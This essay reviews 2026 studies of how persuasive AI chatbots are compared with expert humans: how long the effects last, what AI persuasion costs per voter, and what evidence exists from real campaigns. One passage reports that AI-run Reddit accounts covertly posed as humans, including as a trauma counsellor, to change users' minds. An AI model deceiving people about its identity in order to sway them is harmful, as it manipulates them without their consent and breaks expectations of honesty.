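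The tie also shows how much the contest depended on typing. The debaters wrote about 34 words a minute, far slower than ordinary speech, and they could not paste in prepared text or start writing while they waited for a reply. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that these rules may have slowed the debaters. They also note that the AI beat strangers, and may not have the same advantage over people the listener already knows and trusts.

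In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. This time the researchers instructed the AI to explain what a donation achieves, because the petition experiments had given them reason to doubt that facts about an issue were the best way to get people to act.

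In the June version of the paper, the AI raised donations by 17.2p compared with a control group and the canvassers raised them by 6.4p, a lead of 10.8 percentage points of the bonus. In the revised version, the lead is 14.7 points. The lead is clear, but the June abstract's claim that the AI was nearly three times as effective is shaky because the interval for the canvassers' effect ran from 0 to 12.8p.

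### The coverage and the new title

*أكثر إقناعًا من البشر بثلاثة أضعاف* (2026), in the Bahraini newspaper البلاد, reported that AI was three times more persuasive than humans. That figure comes from the donation experiment, with 18 fundraisers from one company. On political opinions, the AI's effect was only about one and a half times that of the debaters.

Glyn Moody called the results unequivocal in Techdirt's *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans, Including Professional Canvassers And World Championship Debaters* (2026). Moody expects chatbots to become even more persuasive because the knowledge and speed behind their lead keep improving. More knowledge may well help, but more speed is unlikely to, since the chatbots already wrote far faster than anyone could read. The article also quotes Stafford, who again welcomes persuasion by facts.

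In August, Science published *AI chatbots are becoming experts at changing people's minds. What's their secret?*, the news feature that the Chinese commentary discusses. Its subtitle attributes the chatbots' success to "a flood of facts, and the occasional lie". The flood of facts fits the experiments well, but the levers study found no evidence that the lies help.

Three specialist commentators accept that AI did better in the experiments but doubt that it has the same influence outside them: Simon (2026) in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, Linch (2026) in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, and Tadepalli (2026) in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*

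By November 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues had revised the paper and changed its title from "AI systems out-persuade expert humans" to "AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue". They give no reason for the change. They also narrowed the claim in the closing paragraph. The June version called AI a more capable "conversational persuader" than the most expert people the team could recruit, while the revision calls it a more capable persuader "in text-based conversation" than the experts they tested. The new wording fits the evidence better, since nobody in the experiments spoke aloud or met face to face. Most of the press coverage appeared before the title changed.

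### What is left after several months

The revision also added a follow-up, the longest test so far of whether the effects last. The levers study had a shorter one, in which Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants about the same issues again a month after its first experiment. Among returning participants who had talked to GPT-4o, 36% of the original effect remained in one set of conversations and 42% in another. If the original effect was near the study's average of 9.4 percentage points, that leaves 3 to 4 points. Lin and colleagues similarly found that about a third of the effect remained among American voters after 41 days.

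In September 2026 the team invited everyone from the expert-human study to answer again. This was about 10 months after most of the policy discussions and about five months after the rest. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9, about 15% of its original size. The human persuaders' effects had also shrunk substantially. The researchers had not registered this follow-up in advance, but they analysed it with the statistical models they had registered for the original experiments.

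These figures are consistent with most of the change disappearing within weeks and a small part lasting much longer. But they come from different models, issues and countries, so they can't be read as a single forgetting curve. Whether 1.9pp matters depends on how the persuasion is used. It is a small effect for a 14-minute conversation, but a campaign that reached people a few days before a vote would not need the effect to last for months.

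About four and a half months after the donation experiment, participants received a new £1 bonus and decided again how much to give. The researchers detected no remaining effect. The follow-up could show that the large effect had gone, but not whether a small one was left. If the effect on donations had faded at the same rate as the effect on opinions, the original 17.2p would have shrunk to about 2.5p, and even the original experiment had a margin of error of about 6p. The later result also doesn't change the donations participants had already made.

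Hackenburg and colleagues argue that persistence counts against a demand effect. This is sensible, because ten months later few people will remember which way a chatbot argued in a paid survey, let alone want to please the researchers by still agreeing with it, so any change in opinion that remains is probably real.

But the argument applies only to the part of the change that lasted. If the original 12.9pp was all real and 15% of it survived, 1.9pp would remain. The same amount would remain if 5pp was politeness that vanished as soon as people closed the survey, and 24% of the other 7.9pp survived. The follow-up result fits both cases, so it shows that some of the change was real but not how much of the missing 11pp was.

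Other evidence makes it unlikely that politeness explains most of the effect. When Rauchfleisch and Jungherr showed people the chatbot's persuasive instructions beforehand, the effect halved. If participants were mainly trying to please the researchers, making the aim obvious should have increased it. But people may resist a chatbot they know is trying to persuade them while still wanting to help the researchers. A more direct test would tell some participants that the researchers expect opinions to move towards the chatbot's position, tell others that they expect the opposite, and compare their answers.

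## Would the same effects appear in a real campaign?

Hackenburg's experiments used paid participants who had signed up to take surveys. A campaign has to win voters' attention before it can persuade them, and they can stop reading at any moment and will usually hear from the other side as well. Daniel Gayo-Avello made a related point to Science Media Centre Spain, noting that participants in the levers study, unlike voters in a campaign, gave informed consent and received a briefing beforehand.

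Hackenburg and colleagues agree with much of this. They write in the levers study that "real-world deployment of AI persuasion faces a critical bottleneck", because it is unclear how far people will "voluntarily sustain cognitively demanding political discussions" with AI outside a survey. The same passage is in their July 2025 preprint, so the critics of 2026 were expanding on a weakness that the researchers had already named.

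Hackenburg and his colleagues partly defend their sample. Weighting the results to match the UK population by age, sex and education changed little, and earlier research suggests that effects among paid online participants correlate strongly with effects in nationally representative surveys. They therefore expect comparisons, such as which prompt works best, to carry over better than the absolute size of the effects. But people in a representative survey have also agreed to answer questions, so neither check shows what happens when people are free to ignore the chatbot.

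### How many people will talk to a political chatbot?

Felix Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, focuses on attention in a critique in the online publication Transformer. Simon argues that persuasiveness is the easy part, getting someone's attention is difficult, and changing an opinion they already hold is even harder.

The best evidence on attention comes from the Yale team that later tested the fact-heavy prompt on newer models. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) borrow a distinction from the political scientist John Zaller, who held that voters must receive a message before they can accept it. Most experiments on AI measure only acceptance. To measure reception, the team bought ads on Meta's platforms inviting people to talk to a chatbot.

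The first campaign cost $199.74 and produced 55 conversations in which the person wrote at least one message. The second offered $1 for a conversation. Of the 8,253 people who saw that ad, 102 wrote at least one message and 73 wrote at least two.

This is the source of a figure that reached a wide audience through Science's August 2026 news feature. According to 虎嗅网, the feature described an ad shown to 8,000 people, of whom 73 had at least two rounds of conversation, which matches the original. But the commentary's list of key points includes the claim that only 73 people in 8,000 were willing to talk to an AI about politics. That doesn't follow, because someone who scrolls past an offer of a dollar has not refused to discuss politics and may not have noticed the offer. The 0.9% is the response rate for one ad, run by one university before May 2025. The feature apparently added that many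 people already start conversations with AI on their own.

The Yale result supports Simon on attention, at least for campaigns that rely on ads. The claim that changing an existing opinion is even harder depends on how long the change has to last. In the expert-human study, Hackenburg and colleagues found that 48% of people who initially opposed a position supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to the different groups of human persuaders. Opinions can often be changed once someone is in the conversation, but making the change last is harder, since most of the effect had gone by the follow-up.

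### What does it cost to persuade a voter?

Chen and colleagues then compared the cost of AI persuasion with that of ordinary political advertising, using effects from their own survey experiments. In the first, with 5,198 Americans, a chatbot and a three-minute video of a teacher each raised the share of people who supported in-state college tuition for undocumented immigrants by about 13 percentage points. About 5 points remained five weeks later. In the second, which used a newer model and covered three issues, the chatbot did no better than real campaign ads of 30 to 60 seconds.

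| Method | Cost per contact | Assumed number persuaded | Cost per persuaded voter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chatbot, through a survey panel | $2.39 | 5 in 100 | $48 |
| Chatbot, through a Meta ad offering $1 | $2.64 | 5 in 100 | $53 |
| Chatbot, through an ordinary Meta ad | $3.68 | 5 in 100 | $74 |
| YouTube ad that viewers cannot skip | $0.05 | 5 in 10,000 | $100 |

Simon cites this comparison (as $48 to $75 against $100) to argue that persuasion is now, in theory, very cheap. The estimate depends too heavily on its assumptions to support that claim. The Yale team reduced the video's effect by 99% to allow for the difference between a survey and real life, but did not reduce the chatbot's effect at all.

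The 99% reduction came from a survey of 12 academics and campaign practitioners, who estimated how much of its effect a YouTube ad would keep outside the experiment. The median estimate was 14%, but Chen and colleagues used the lowest, 1%. With the median, the YouTube ad would cost about $7 per persuaded voter rather than $100. If the chatbot also kept only 14% of its effect, its cost per persuaded voter would rise to roughly $340 to $530.

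A person who has chosen to type a reply is presumably paying more attention than someone waiting for a video to end, which is a reason to treat the two differently. But the team noticed from the transcripts that people from the survey panel were more persuadable, or more willing to engage, than people who came through Meta. The calculation also treats a conversation in which the person wrote one message as equivalent to a full survey conversation, which had a median of four turns. Counting only the 73 people who wrote at least twice raises the $53 figure to about $73.

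Chen and colleagues acknowledge the uneven discount and describe the exercise as a way of setting bounds. It shows only that a chatbot could be cheaper than advertising if its full effect held up outside the survey. The team did not measure votes, so a "persuaded voter" here means one more person, on balance, who supports a tuition policy five weeks later.

They also concluded that advertising is much easier to scale up. This is clearly true compared with survey panels, because Prolific had only about 110,000 active users in the United States, and talking to all of them would win over about 5,500 people. It is less clear for Meta. By the team's figures, showing the $1 ad to 130 million adults would win over 57,000 people, and showing the YouTube ad to 42 million would win over 21,000. The two methods therefore win over almost the same share of the people who see the ad. This result also depends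 on the 99% discount, without which YouTube's share would be far higher.

### Reach matters more than skill

Ben Tappin, Hackenburg's co-author, makes the general version of this argument in *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* (2025). He points out that widely seen content often reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content, whereas the most persuasive messages are rarely tens of times as persuasive as average ones. An average message that is widely seen will therefore usually have more effect than a highly persuasive one with a typical audience.

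In the levers study, the most persuasive combination of settings was only about 1.7 times as effective as the average condition, while the number of people a campaign reaches can vary by far more than that.

A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that a campaign has one conversation with each person it reaches. Then:

average change in the population = share reached × effect per person × share of the effect retained

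The figures below are an illustration, not a forecast. They use the effects from the levers study and assume that 40% of each effect remains after a month, roughly as that study found. The 0.9% is the response rate for the Yale team's $1 ad, and the 20% is invented.

| Example | Share reached | Effect per person | Share retained | Average change, in points out of 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
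| Average chatbot, Meta ad | 0.9% | 9.4 | 40% | 0.03 |
| Most persuasive chatbot, Meta ad | 0.9% | 15.9 | 40% | 0.06 |
| Average chatbot, a fifth of voters | 20% | 9.4 | 40% | 0.75 |

Switching to the most persuasive chatbot adds about 0.02 points, while reaching a fifth of voters adds about 0.7. Even these small effects are probably overestimated, because the calculation assumes that someone who answers an ad is equivalent to someone who talks for nine minutes in a paid survey.

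In *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade*, Nyhan, Pan and colleagues (2026) expect reach to stay low. They think most people will keep consuming little political news however widely AI spreads, and that AI will mostly reinforce existing habits. This is a forecast by political scientists rather than a measurement.

Tappin's argument is less reassuring about the companies behind popular assistants, because they already have the audience that a campaign would have to build for its chatbot. In the expert-human study, Hackenburg and colleagues note that hundreds of millions of people talk to such assistants every week, sometimes about politics. They worry that influence could pass to the developers, who decide which positions their models will and will not argue for. A small slant in a widely used assistant could matter more than a very persuasive campaign chatbot that hardly anyone uses.

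### Opponents and warnings

The illustration leaves out the opposing campaign. Stafford argues that anyone whom a chatbot persuades in one direction will probably meet persuasion in the other, especially during an election, and that whatever led them to their original opinion will still be there afterwards. If one campaign reached 20% of voters and its rival 15%, and their messages cancelled out, the net change in the last row of the table would fall from 0.75 points to 0.19. That assumption about cancelling out is untested, as is Broockman's similar guess about rival chatbots.

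Opponents can also attack the chatbot itself as biased. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, tested such an attack on 2,144 Americans who held a mistaken belief about economics, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. ChatGPT tried to persuade them of the view most economists hold. Some participants first saw a warning that ChatGPT's training data favoured the party they opposed. The strongest version of the warning added a photograph of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, with a politician from that party.

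Without a warning, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. With the strongest warning it fell by 0.86, or 28% less (95% interval 16% to 40%). The share of people who abandoned the belief altogether dropped from 34.4% to 22.1%. People who had seen the strongest warning stayed interested in the conversation, writing more and arguing back more.

The true reduction is probably a little larger than 28%. Everyone in the experiment talked to ChatGPT, and the researchers had selected people because they held the belief, so some would have given a milder answer the second time even without the conversation. Subtracting that drift from both figures would shrink the effect but leave the 0.34-point gap unchanged, so the percentage reduction would be larger.

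People seem to distrust a chatbot for being biased rather than for being an AI. In the Yale team's first experiment, a chatbot that said it was an AI and one that claimed to be human were equally persuasive. A law that only required bots to identify themselves might therefore change very little, whereas a rival who convinced voters that a bot was biased could remove a good part of its effect. Most of the effect survived even the strongest warning, though. ChatGPT was also arguing for a consensus among economists, not for a candidate, so the result could be quite different for a bot that openly works for a party.

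### Does AI persuade people outside experiments?

In an article for Forethought, a research organisation, Linch accepts that AI beat the professionals in Hackenburg's experiments but still rates current systems between an average person and an average professional at persuasion. Linch acknowledges giving more weight to an overall impression of what AI has done in the world than to the experiments.

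Part of the disagreement is about what counts as persuasion. Linch includes mass persuasion, capturing attention, building relationships and deception. A system can win a 14-minute text conversation and be mediocre at all of these, so Linch's rating does not contradict the expert-human study. The rating is also hard to check because it is an impression, with no sample or margin of error.

One of Linch's own examples suggests that AI can be more persuasive in a real setting than in a test. Researchers in Zurich secretly ran accounts powered by GPT-4o on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change it. The accounts seem to have changed minds more often than about 98% of human users. In an earlier OpenAI test, contractors rated arguments written for such discussions, and the same model scored around the 78th percentile. The Reddit users were unpaid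 and could read other replies or ignore the bot.

AI has probably been more persuasive than most people in at least one place outside a survey. But that forum is an unusually favourable setting, because its users come to hear arguments against their own opinions. The accounts also used false identities, including that of a trauma counsellor. The Zurich experiment is therefore weak evidence of how AI would affect voters who never asked for an argument.

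### Campaigns are already trying it

In the November 2026 revision of the expert-human study, Hackenburg and colleagues write that political campaigns and covert influence operations reportedly use AI to hold two-way text conversations. One of their sources, NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026), describes platforms that train bots to sound like a candidate and talk to thousands of voters at once. Aaron Sheeks, who runs one such platform, Akillion, told NPR that many of its clients were running for office. Others in the political texting business said that texts are a limited and annoying tool and that AI won't improve them. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) reports that campaigns are experimenting with AI texts, mostly to hear from more voters and sometimes to persuade them.

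Texting reduces the attention problem because the campaign starts the conversation instead of waiting for somebody to click on an ad. It may also reduce the AI's advantage, since text messages are short and the AI's lead over the debaters depended on how much it could write. A texting bot's main attraction is probably that it can talk to thousands of people at once for very little money.

These reports show that campaigns use the technology, but not that it works. They are therefore consistent with the economist Karthik Tadepalli's argument, in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, that there is no sign of large effects in actual use. The absence of such signs could mean that AI persuades poorly outside the laboratory, that campaigns have hardly used it, or that nobody is measuring its effects.

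Low use explains at least some of the missing evidence. If campaigns were still experimenting in the autumn of 2026, there had not been much AI persuasion to observe. A change of 0.75 points in average opinion, the largest in the illustration above, would also be very hard to see in ordinary polls, and harder still to trace to a chatbot. The missing evidence does count against the most alarming claims, because a technology already moving whole electorates by ten points would be difficult to overlook. But it can't rule out an effect big enough to decide a close election.

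A campaign could settle much of this by choosing at random which voters on its phone list the bot texts, then having a separate pollster survey everyone on the list, including those who never replied to the bot. The difference between the texted and untexted groups would reflect both how many voters the bot reached and how much it persuaded them. Campaigns care about this combined effect, which no survey experiment measures.

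### Could the surveys underestimate the effect?

Walter Quattrociocchi argues that the measured effects are "likely conservative", mainly because people use AI repeatedly in everyday life. He also pointed out to Science Media Centre Spain that participants knew they were talking to an AI.

The point about repetition is serious because the effects of several conversations could add up. Suppose, again only as an illustration, that someone has a persuasive conversation every month, that each adds 9.4 points, and that 40% of the accumulated change survives until the next. After each conversation, their opinion would eventually be about 16 points above where it started (9.4 ÷ 0.6), compared with 9.4 after the first. The real figure could easily be lower, because the tenth conversation on a subject will contain fewer new arguments than the first. Hackenburg and colleagues list repeated conversations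 as a question for future research.

The point about awareness is weaker, because the Yale chatbot was no more persuasive when it claimed to be human. Trust that grows over months of use could still make a difference, and the Yale team expected chatbots to become more persuasive as people come to rely on them. But everyday assistants aren't usually told to argue for one side. People may get a lot of political information from them without a steady push in one direction, so the effects of frequent use would add up only if the answers consistently leaned the same way.
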